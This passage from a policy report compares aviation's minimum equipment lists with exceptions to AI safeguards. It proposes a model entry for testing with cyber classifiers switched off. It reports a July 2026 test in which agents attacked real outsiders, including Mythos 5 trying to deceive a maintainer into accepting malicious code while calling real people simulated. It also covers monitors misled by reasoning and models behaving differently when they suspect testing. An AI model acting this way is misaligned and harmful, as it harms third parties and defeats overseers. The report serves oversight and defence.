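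Whether such penalties deter airlines depends on how often the FAA catches violations, and nobody knows that rate. Suppose an airline uses the wrong entry to avoid a delay that would cost about $5,000, roughly the average for a technical delay in Europe. If the penalty is $325,000, the airline loses money on average when the FAA catches more than one case in 65. If the airline can settle for 15% of the penalty, the FAA has to catch about one in ten.

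### Withdrawing the authority

The FAA can also take away an operator's permission to use an MEL. An inspector may start this process if an airline takes no active steps to update its list after a mandatory change. Under the FAA's *Revised Minimum Equipment List (MEL) LOA D095 and LOA D195 Templates* (2025), private operators' letters of authorisation have no expiry date but become invalid if the operator breaks their terms while using the list.

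For a large airline, this would be a very severe sanction. Without an MEL, any inoperative item can ground an aircraft. At American's rates of 0.42 to 0.60 deferrals per aircraft, and assuming they were spread at random, between 34% and 45% of the fleet would have at least one open defect at any moment. All those aircraft would have to stop flying until mechanics repaired them. A regulator will hesitate to disrupt so many passengers' travel, so the threat is probably more credible against a small operator.

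Withdrawing only the right to extend repair intervals is a narrower sanction and easier to use.

### Forms of misuse

The audits, penalty cases and accidents show several ways to misuse an MEL, some of which would be easier than others for an inspector to find in the airline's records.

| Form of misuse | Example | Can an inspector see it in the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | American's MD-82 | Often, by comparing the diagnosis with the entry |
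| Missed procedure or restriction | The MD-83 in prohibited airspace | A flight restriction, yes; a skipped physical check, often not |
| Expired interval | A category C item still open on day 11 with no extension | Yes, from the dates |
| Routine extensions | An airline that extends most of its category C items | Yes, by counting them |
| Deferral to make up for poor stocks of parts | An airline that stops keeping a common spare | Partly, from orders and delivery dates |
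| Defect left out of the log | Voepass's de-icing fault | No |

None of the penalty cases above involved an expired interval. Airlines may miss these deadlines less often because their tracking systems warn them, or the FAA may settle such cases without announcing them. An airline can also keep an interval from expiring on paper by falsely recording a repair.

Routine extensions and shortages of parts are harder to judge, because a single instance is usually lawful. An airline cannot keep every spare at every airport, and a supplier may fail to deliver. Misuse begins when an airline plans to rely on the repair interval, and perhaps the extension too, instead of stocking parts. The complaint about American alleged that the airline had cut its stocks of spare parts and deferred more repairs. The auditors confirmed the rise in deferrals, but the cut in stocks was not one of the four allegations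 they listed as confirmed. An inspector would need to compare the reasons for deferrals before and after the alleged cut to establish a link between the two.

### Can inspectors rely on the airline's own records?

Critics can point out that inspectors mostly see what the airline has chosen to write down. An airline that records its defects carefully gives the FAA evidence against itself. The FAA's weekend review of American had a further weakness, because the team relied on files written by the inspectors it was supposed to be checking.

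Defenders of the system can reply that the records made the American violations traceable. The FAA could count 58 flights by the two MD-83s and give the dates when the first one flew. In the MD-82 case, it could allege that what the mechanics deferred did not match what they had diagnosed. Without a deferral system, a mechanic could have dealt with the fault in an informal note, as Air Ontario's pilots did, and the FAA might have had no entry to compare with it.

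The American audit supports the defenders on one point, because better records would have helped little unless the FAA had used them. The FAA already had the deferral counts and the airline's own reports of misuse, but it analysed too little of this material and was late in inspecting the MEL programme. The aircraft in the first violation also flew ten more times after the inspector told the airline about it.

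The critics are right about defects that never reach the log. To find these, an inspector needs evidence that the airline's maintenance staff did not produce, such as fault messages from the aircraft, an unannounced inspection on the apron, or a complaint from an employee. India's regulator found its many recurring defects in 2025 by inspecting operations at airports, and a complaint led to the audit of American. The FAA at first dismissed that complaint's MEL allegation for lack of data, although it could have obtained the data much more easily than the complainant.

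## What an equipment-list exception for AI safeguards would look like

FAA inspectors could trace American's improper deferrals because each one was logged with a date and a stated fault. An AI developer that runs a model without one of its usual safeguards may leave no comparable record, because most of the rules it works under make little provision for exceptions. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the minimum equipment list to AI, so the entry below is new. It is based on a British test in July 2026 in which two safeguards were off at once and a model attacked a real software project.

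### What developers may do when a safeguard is missing

Five sets of rules matter most. Three are the safety frameworks of the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The fourth is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The fifth is SB 53, a California law that has applied to the largest developers since January 2026.

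Anthropic's framework used to contain the nearest thing to an MEL entry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. By version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework could approve interim measures until the safeguards were ready, if these gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. Examples included blocking some responses or moving users to a weaker model.

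In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with a substantially different one, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none on exceptions. The company could explain a missing safeguard in a risk report, but the people running the model without it would need to know much sooner.

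The table therefore uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is the closest precedent. It also gives the date of each version, because developers revise these policies often.

| Rules | Item named? | Conditions for going without it | Deadline | Approver | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | As a set, for each capability level | Interim measures give the same assurance | None | Chief executive and responsible officer | Plan shared with the board |
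| OpenAI (April 2025) | No | A rival has released a comparable system with weaker safeguards, and overall risk does not rise meaningfully | None | Company leadership | Public acknowledgement |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No | No exception; the safety case must be adequate before general release | None | A company governance body | Safety case |
| EU code (July 2025) | Yes, for security measures | An alternative meets the same objective | None | Not specified | Documents for the EU's AI Office |
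| SB 53 (September 2025) | No | No exception; developers must follow their own frameworks | None | Not specified | Changes to the framework, published with reasons |

None of them sets a date by which a missing safeguard must be restored. OpenAI's exception also depends on what a competitor has done, so it would not help the company if its own filter broke. The EU code comes closer to an MEL because it lets a developer replace one security measure with another of equal effect, much as an MEL proviso can transfer a function to other equipment. If a model's risks become unacceptable, a developer that has signed the code must reduce them before continuing, by withdrawing the model if necessary.

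SB 53 creates something like aviation's legal default, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. A developer that cannot keep a promise must either stop the affected work or change the promise, and it must publish any material change within 30 days. Rewriting the framework to cover a week-long fault would be like changing an aircraft's design because one autopilot failed. The developer decides what its framework contains, so a better solution would be to include a list of permitted exceptions. Breaching any proviso on that list would then breach the framework, so the state could enforce the proviso.

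### The test of July 2026

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber security exercise to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AI agents, meaning models that work through long tasks on their own, had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models.

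AISI left out two safeguards on purpose. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses of a model, to measure everything the models could do. It also gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Both choices were common in the field. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

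In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used deception to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

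This went on from 25 to 28 July. On the last morning, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

In MEL terms, two items were inoperative at once, under a judgement made for earlier models. UK AISI acknowledges that it had once considered the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The agents also had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, because testers had not thought that models trained to behave well would need one.

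### A model entry

An MEL normally covers equipment that has failed, whereas AISI switched the classifiers off deliberately. The same form still works because the people involved need to know what is off, what compensates for it and when it must be on again.

There would be two lists, as in aviation. The developer's master list would set out which safeguards anyone may switch off on a particular model, and for what purpose. The testing organisation's list could be stricter than the master list but not looser. This entry is for the testing organisation's list, and its numbers are illustrative.

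| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Cyber classifiers on one named version of a model |
| Number installed | 1 set |
| Number required | 0 for an approved test of cyber capability; 1 for all other uses |
| Interval | Category A: ten runs or three days, whichever ends first |
| Provisos | May be off, provided that (a) the test machines cannot reach the public internet, (b) no exception is open for network isolation, (c) a person has completed the task by the intended route, and (d) a live monitor that can stop the run is working |
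| (M) procedures, before the first run | Try to reach outside addresses from the test machines and confirm that every attempt fails. Copy the necessary tools onto the test network. Issue credentials that expire with the interval. Test the emergency shutdown. |
| (O) procedures, for every run | Label the run "CYBER CLASSIFIERS OFF" on the operators' and security team's screens. Tell the model what is out of bounds. Have a named person on duty who can stop the run. Stop all runs at the first action outside the task. |
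| Approver | A named senior person outside the test team, with the developer's agreement |
| Log | Model version, reason, approver, start time, results of each check, number of runs, anything unexpected, and time of closure |
| Closure | Withdraw the credentials, switch the classifiers on, and confirm that they block a standard test request |

The entry allows no exception for public use. If the classifiers on a released model failed, the developer would have to stop offering the model or move users to one that did not need classifiers, much as Anthropic's older framework suggested.

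Someone outside the test team approves the exception, because the team wants its results. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government's cyber security service published in November 2026, is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise this kind of testing. The developer also has to agree, since AISI can switch off the classifiers only because developers trust it as a testing partner. Neither approver is a regulator, and none of the five sets of rules has a regulator approve exceptions.

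### Why isolation needs checking

Proviso (b) bars using both exceptions at the same time. It follows EASA's rule that an operator may not defer an item that justifies another item's entry. The classifiers can be off only because the model cannot reach anyone outside, so a team that needs open internet access cannot use this entry.

Proviso (a) would be weak without the check in the (M) procedures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

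Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these cases with AISI's, where the access was deliberate. If a form had asked only whether isolation was in place, the staff in Anthropic's cases would presumably have answered yes. Trying to connect from the test machine takes minutes and would probably have exposed the mistake. Somebody has to verify the isolation, as with an aircraft's backup equipment.

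A single check can also go out of date if somebody changes the network during the series, so the tester should repeat it after every change and log each result.

A second entry could cover tests that do need the open internet, provided the classifiers stay on. It would suit studies of how agents behave with ordinary online tools, but it would be less useful for measuring the most a model can do in cyber security, because the classifiers might block the abilities under test. There is also little evidence on how well the classifiers would protect against behaviour like that in the July case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that case many times in simulation, but always with the classifiers off.

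If a test needed open access and no classifiers, the team would have to apply for separate permission outside the list, as an airline asks Airbus for a temporary deviation. The safety case would then have to rest on another safeguard, such as a gateway that lets agents download from approved addresses and blocks all others. UK AISI says it already used detailed network controls of this kind in all its other evaluations. An approver who compared the July exercise with the others would have had good reason to ask why it was different.

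### What might have prevented the attack

Isolation is the part of the entry most likely to have worked. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, and AISI found no attempt by the agents to break out of the test environment into its other systems. With no route to the outside, an agent could have had the same intentions and written the same code without reaching anyone. Tools copied onto the network in advance would have met the need for downloads. But a real attacker has the internet, so the tests would have been less realistic and might have understated what the models could do.

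The results also suggest why a technical barrier is worth more than the model's own restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to study why models stopped short of attacking an outsider. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Other models, including Anthropic's later Opus 5, mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that stops because of practical obstacles will probably go further when those obstacles are smaller.

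The live monitor might have stopped the attack early, depending on what it watched. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by describing real people as part of the simulation, though the evidence did not support this. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could be misled by the same claim. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, this is why Anthropic's monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the model's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents. The live monitor should therefore respond to the agent's actions, such as contacting an address outside the test. AISI's staff caught the July incident through outgoing traffic, without having to interpret the model's reasoning.

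Proviso (c), which requires checking that the task can be solved, would have removed one reason for unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the check could not have prevented them all.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested written instructions more directly. They stopped the original run just before the attack and edited the summary the model uses to remember its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

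The explicit ban clearly helped and takes almost no effort to add, so the entry includes one among its procedures. But with so few samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also note that testers would often put such a ban in the main instructions, where it might work better or worse. Until somebody measures that, a proviso that relies on the model following an instruction is too weak to justify switching off another safeguard. The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

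### What would only have limited or recorded it

The limit of ten runs ensures that somebody reads the results before the next batch, but it makes sense only after isolation has made each run much safer. It would not have prevented the first unsanctioned action. With the internet open, about one Mythos 5 run in five included at least one such action, so no limit would have been low enough to make running that way acceptable.

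How much a review would catch depends on how often a model misbehaves. The table applies the July rates to a batch of ten runs, assuming the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of at least one in a batch of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 25% |

A review after ten runs would very probably have exposed the problem with Mythos 5, and the team could have cancelled the other 33. It would probably have missed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for July, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Isolation would also prevent this.

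The review has to finish before the next batch starts, because the limit would have no effect if the team ran all the batches at once.

Labels and the log would not have stopped anything by themselves. They might have helped the security team understand the strange traffic sooner, although the team was looking at the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. The log is more useful afterwards, for finding out whether the same thing has happened before.

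Anthropic's search for similar incidents gives an idea of how hard that can be without a good log. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. This scan missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

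A register of every run with cyber safeguards off would have given the company a much better starting point. But the company could not have used it to find the runs with accidental internet access unless someone had also recorded the result of a connection test, because a register based only on what the team believed about the network would have contained the same mistake.

Requiring a named approver could have mattered more than the paperwork, because someone would have had to sign a statement that open access and disabled classifiers were acceptable for Mythos 5 in particular. Having to sign might have prompted the review that AISI did not carry out in time, or the approver might have signed because earlier tests had gone well. The bar on both exceptions is safer because it leaves the approver no choice.

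The maintainer stopped the most serious attack in July by refusing to accept the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious also opened it in a secure, isolated environment. No entry can rely on such precautions, because a proviso is a condition that the tester has to meet, and these people did not know that a test was taking place.

### Extensions

The entry limits the exception to ten runs for safety, because each run is another opportunity for harm. It also has a three-day administrative limit, meant to keep an unfinished exception from staying open because everyone has forgotten it. The entry should state the purpose of each limit, which the letter C on an aircraft's list does not.

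The rules on extensions would follow from this:

- Nobody may extend the ten runs. More runs need a new exception, which the approver can grant only after the review of the previous batch.
- The approver may extend the three days once, by up to three more, if something outside the team's control has held up the test, such as a fault in the developer's service. The team may then use only the runs it has left.
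- Interesting results, a publication date or a busy schedule are not valid reasons.
- The developer must hear of the extension before it starts, since notice after three days could arrive too late for it to object.

Expiring credentials would enforce the time limit automatically. An aircraft can still take off on the eleventh day of a ten-day deferral unless someone stops it, but a tester whose access to the unfiltered model has expired has to request it again. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and tested shutdown procedures.

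An exception can expire while the classifiers are still not working, so closing it should require a separate test that they work. For instance, if the team switched them off by changing a setting on a shared system and nobody changed it back, the next person to use that system might have no filter and no label to warn them.

### Repeated exceptions

Without a rule on repeats, a team could close an exception after ten runs and open another an hour later, as an airline can restart a repair interval by recording a repair that does not last. The simplest remedy is to count exceptions for each safeguard on each model version across the whole organisation. After three such exceptions within 90 days, the approver could not grant another until the organisation had determined why it kept needing them.

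Mythos 5's 43 runs would have needed five batches, so the rule would have stopped the exercise after 30 runs even if nothing had gone wrong. For a single exercise, that would be a nuisance. But AISI switched off classifiers whenever it wanted to measure a model's full cyber capability, so a count would soon have shown that this was a normal way of working and had never been an exception.

In aviation, an exception that has become permanent needs an approved modification to the aircraft. The equivalent for a testing organisation would be a permanent facility designed for models without classifiers. It would have its own isolation, monitoring and shutdown, and a safety case that does not depend on how the models behave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and the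 facility would have to meet that standard.

AISI has in effect taken this route. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that UK AISI could resume most evaluations after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Open internet access used to be the default, but now needs an active justification each time. The MEL form suits the decision to allow open access well, because that decision should be rare and somebody has to make it afresh for each test.

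Every approval should also lapse when a new version of the model arrives, because one version's behavior can reveal little about the next's. The table illustrates this with results from 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. It gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, with each company's models in order of release.

| Anthropic model | Share of runs | OpenAI model | Share of runs |
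|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

An approver who relied on experience with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would have badly underestimated what came next. The low figure for Mythos 5.1 doesn't justify relaxing the conditions, because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested and may have held back for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, it reasoned that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

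For AI, EASA's caution about approvals carried over from other aircraft types would therefore have to apply to every new version of a model. Versions may be only months apart, so a testing organisation would have to redo its safety assessments far more often than an aircraft manufacturer does.

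## Where the comparison between aircraft and AI holds and where it fails

A testing organisation could already fill in an entry for switched-off cyber classifiers. But aviation's entries depend on facts about aircraft that may have no counterpart in AI. Aircraft parts fail at known rates, mostly by accident. A repair restores a design that a regulator has certified, and that regulator can ground the aircraft. AI differs on all of these points, although aviation's own practice is also looser than this description.

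### Nobody knows how reliable most safeguards are

EASA's time limit for an important item depends on how often the item breaks and how likely a catastrophe is while it is broken. An AI developer could measure how often a filter breaks by logging each outage. The likelihood of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people are trying to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and what the remaining safeguards would stop.

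The developer would also need a target to compare the result with. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, notes that AI rules lack such targets, while aviation has a one-in-a-billion limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

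Reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain, partly because researchers have few shared measures of how well safeguards perform in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that the field has no reliable way to assess how well training makes a model behave as intended.

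The strength of AI safeguards can be measured to some extent. AISI found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, but bypassing those against biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Expert time measures effort rather than a failure rate, but it can show whether a safeguard is getting stronger or weaker.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, proposed a way to estimate risk from the effort an attack takes. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to make the model fulfil them. The developer records how long this takes, then combines this time with expert estimates of how many novices would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. The result is an estimate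 of the extra harm expected each year from releasing the model.

They also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold, so a one-month deadline for fixing the safeguards or restricting access was short enough. This is the closest thing in AI to a calculated repair interval, but it relies on a novice needing weeks or months of help before doing serious harm, while EASA's reasoning is that a time limit keeps a dangerous state rare across a fleet.

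Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and the choice of one month arbitrary. They also warn that a month would be too long if a user could cause the harm in days. If an agent can attack an outsider during a single run, as happened in July 2026, there is almost no delay to rely on.

### Would engineering judgement do instead?

Aviation regulators also do without failure rates in some cases. EASA accepts experienced judgement for simple, conventional systems on some aircraft, if redundancy, separation and reliability in service support it. Regulators do not require a measured failure rate for aircraft software either. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a whole function, such as flight control. Software developers instead follow the DO-178C standard, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025,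 *Catastrophic Liability*).

Few AI safeguards meet EASA's condition. A trained classifier is neither simple nor conventional, because its developer cannot list the inputs it will miss. Restrictions on what a model can reach come much closer to meeting it. Blocked network routes, expiring passwords and emergency shutdowns are ordinary computing with decades of use behind them, and an engineer can test them directly. Their failures are often due to setup mistakes, which a check can reveal.

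Even a simple safeguard needs a good record in the conditions where it will be used. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a filter that compares an AI agent's proposed actions with 174 fixed rules, all of which an engineer can read. The filter missed about 6% of dangerous actions in a set of cases that its developers had used to add missing rules, and 53% in another set from an area the rules did not target.

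On this evidence, engineering judgement could justify relying on tested isolation while a classifier is off, but not the reverse.

### People look for the missing safeguard

An aircraft is no more likely to meet ice because its de-icing equipment is broken, but people who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its safeguards. If a filter is off 1% of the time, a calculation like EASA's would count 1% of attacks as meeting no filter. If attackers learn about the gap, they could make most of their attacks during that 1%.

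A developer can reduce this problem by limiting who knows about an exception. An aircraft's placard can be displayed openly in the cockpit, but while an AI safeguard is off, the developer should tell only its operators, its security team and a regulator, and publish the details later. Secrecy does little to protect a public service, because users can discover that the filter no longer blocks them, so it is safer to refuse exceptions on publicly available models. Even then, the model itself can be dangerous. The agents in July 2026 attacked outsiders without anyone trying to misuse them.

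One method of attack may also defeat several safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincided, which is no better than using one technique. In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques shared many of these weaknesses.

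Yang measured the effect on 560 dangerous actions, using the fixed rules and several AI models acting as judges. The last column shows the misses when only one of the two safeguards was working.

| Safeguards | Predicted misses if independent | Actual misses | Misses with one safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.5% without the rules, 13.4% without the judge |

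Both judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. Yang could not determine how much of this came from a shared weakness and how much from cases that were hard for any judge. The rules and the judge missed actions almost independently of each other.

By these figures, switching off one of the two judges only doubles the misses, because the second judge was adding little. Switching off either the rules or the judge in the mixed pair raises the misses at least eightfold. When granting exceptions, a developer should therefore be most reluctant to switch off the safeguard that differs most from the others.

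Yang did not test the safeguards against attackers who adapted to them, and such attackers would probably get more through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against adaptive attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and could not show that any pair failed independently.

In aircraft, too, a single fault can affect more than one system. At Madrid, one faulty relay may have both heated the temperature probe and disabled the take-off warning. But engineers can trace a relay's connections on a wiring diagram, and they have no equivalent way to see which inputs will cause errors in two trained models at once.

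A developer can still measure part of the protection lost through an exception by repeating its usual test attacks with the safeguard off. Testing each safeguard alone would be a poor substitute. In Yang's study, an extra set of rules cut the rule filter's own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had let through.

### The baseline keeps changing

A repaired aircraft matches its certified design again, but an AI system has no comparable fixed reference. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation as a useful but imperfect model because AI capabilities change so quickly that an audit before release must assess something that keeps changing. It adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

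Safeguards can change even faster than models. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its filters every 24 hours to cover newly discovered attacks. If it switched a filter off for three days, the version it switched back on might differ from the one the approver had assessed.

Users may not know which version of a model they are using. Yang requested a particular model as one of the judges, but the service supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only evidence of the change was one field in the log. This would be like fitting an aircraft part without checking its part number.

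An AI safeguard can also weaken when nobody has changed it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers may develop new methods after release, whereas an aircraft part does not stop working because of a discovery made elsewhere. The developer has no obvious moment to record the defect, so it has to keep testing.

Approvals that lapse with every new version would be impractical for a filter that changes daily. A better rule would let an approval continue as long as each updated filter passes the same test. Someone would also have to add new attacks to the test, or a filter could keep passing while becoming less useful.

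A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the related criticism that AI researchers concentrate on using safety cases to justify a system at release, whereas safety engineers maintain them from early development until the system goes out of use. A log of exceptions would help keep a safety case up to date by providing new evidence about which safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

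### When is a safeguard inoperative?

A dead landing light is easy to recognise, but it is harder to classify a filter that blocked 95% of dangerous test requests last month and blocks 85% now.

Aviation offers a partial answer to what counts as a working safeguard, because it judges an item against approved limits and can list a partial loss of function separately. An AI developer could set similar limits in advance, such as the share of test requests a filter must block or the minimum time an expert should need to bypass it. The developer could not require a working safeguard to be impossible to bypass, because AISI's results suggest that every safeguard would then be permanently inoperative.

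The test has to be large enough to detect a real change. On 100 requests, a filter with a true block rate of 90% will usually score anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance. With 1,000 requests, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

A safeguard's measured performance also depends on how success is defined. Yang's judges sometimes referred an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. Counting these referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as a catch only if a human is available to review it, so an entry for a safeguard that makes referrals should require a reviewer on duty.

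Developers also have an incentive to choose tests that their safeguards pass. In November 2026, AISI reported that one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. Each entry should therefore include the test used to set its limit, and someone outside the team that built the safeguard should choose that test.

### Who could refuse an exception?

An aviation regulator approves a list before an airline uses it. The authorities with powers over AI mostly act afterwards.

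| Power | FAA | European Commission | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exceptions in advance | Yes | No procedure for this | No |
| Stop use of the product | Yes | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| Fines | Proposed $4.1 million in one deferral case | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The law allows it to request measures against a serious risk, including withdrawal of the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Since 10 August, further rules have governed how it evaluates models, selects independent experts and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

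Article 93 contains no procedure for approving a missing safeguard in advance, but its provision for a "structured dialogue" might serve the purpose. The Commission's AI Office may open this dialogue with a developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. The developer could include a list of permitted exceptions and their conditions in its offer. This would be an improvised use of a power meant for dealing with particular risks, and the Commission might refuse.

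The Commission has also moved slowly in its first major cases. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their agents had hacked other organisations during tests, and the Commission requested information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. A three-day exception would have expired long before then. The FAA, by contrast, expects to be told of an extended repair interval within 24 hours.

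The AI Act also exempts research, and legal experts question whether the Act covers incidents during testing. If it does not, the Commission may have little power over the tests where a list of exceptions would be most useful.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear in California what counts as a company breaking its own framework. A list of exceptions would make some violations obvious, which would help the state but also give companies a reason not to write the list.

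It also gives their staff a reason not to record exceptions, as at Voepass, where crews left defects out of the log. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends following aviation in separating reporting from liability, and in keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate from one another. It argues that without separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

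Outside approval does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes part of the problem to relying too heavily on Boeing to certify its own work, and argues that AI auditors must be independent. Until a regulator has the power to approve a developer's exceptions, such auditors could review them, but they could not order the developer to stop.

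### Better decisions or better paperwork?

Developers already relax safeguards for some users. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of safety researchers who need a model that refuses less and medical researchers who need to discuss dangerous pathogens. It describes identity checks and monitoring that developers might use in such cases, but no standard time limit.

A company with a list would have to decide in advance which safeguards may be missing, who can approve their absence and what must happen first. Current frameworks leave much of this open. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

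Their scores also suggest which parts of aviation's system AI developers could adopt soonest. The table compares the median company with an imaginary one that adopts the best practice found at any of the 12.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |
| All areas | 18% | 51% |

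AI companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but even the best risk analysis practices scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing. The scores cover written commitments and involve subjective judgement, so they do not measure how safely the companies behave.

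A list could make unmeasured risk look measured, which is an argument against having one. A three-day limit looks the same whether it came from a calculation or a guess. Staff may also request more exceptions once a form exists, and approvers may find it hard to refuse a request that meets every listed condition.

Other industries have had this problem. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation already wanted to do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) supports the use of safety cases but acknowledges criticism that they give false assurance. It found little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic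 overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies could depend on how an entry is worded. A company can honestly write that a named manager has accepted an unmeasured risk for three days, but if it writes that the system is safe without the safeguard for that long, it is claiming knowledge it does not have. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a role in safety engineering similar to this manager's, the "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

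Each time limit should also come with its basis, whether that is a calculation, a test, engineering judgement or administrative convenience.

### What transfers without failure rates

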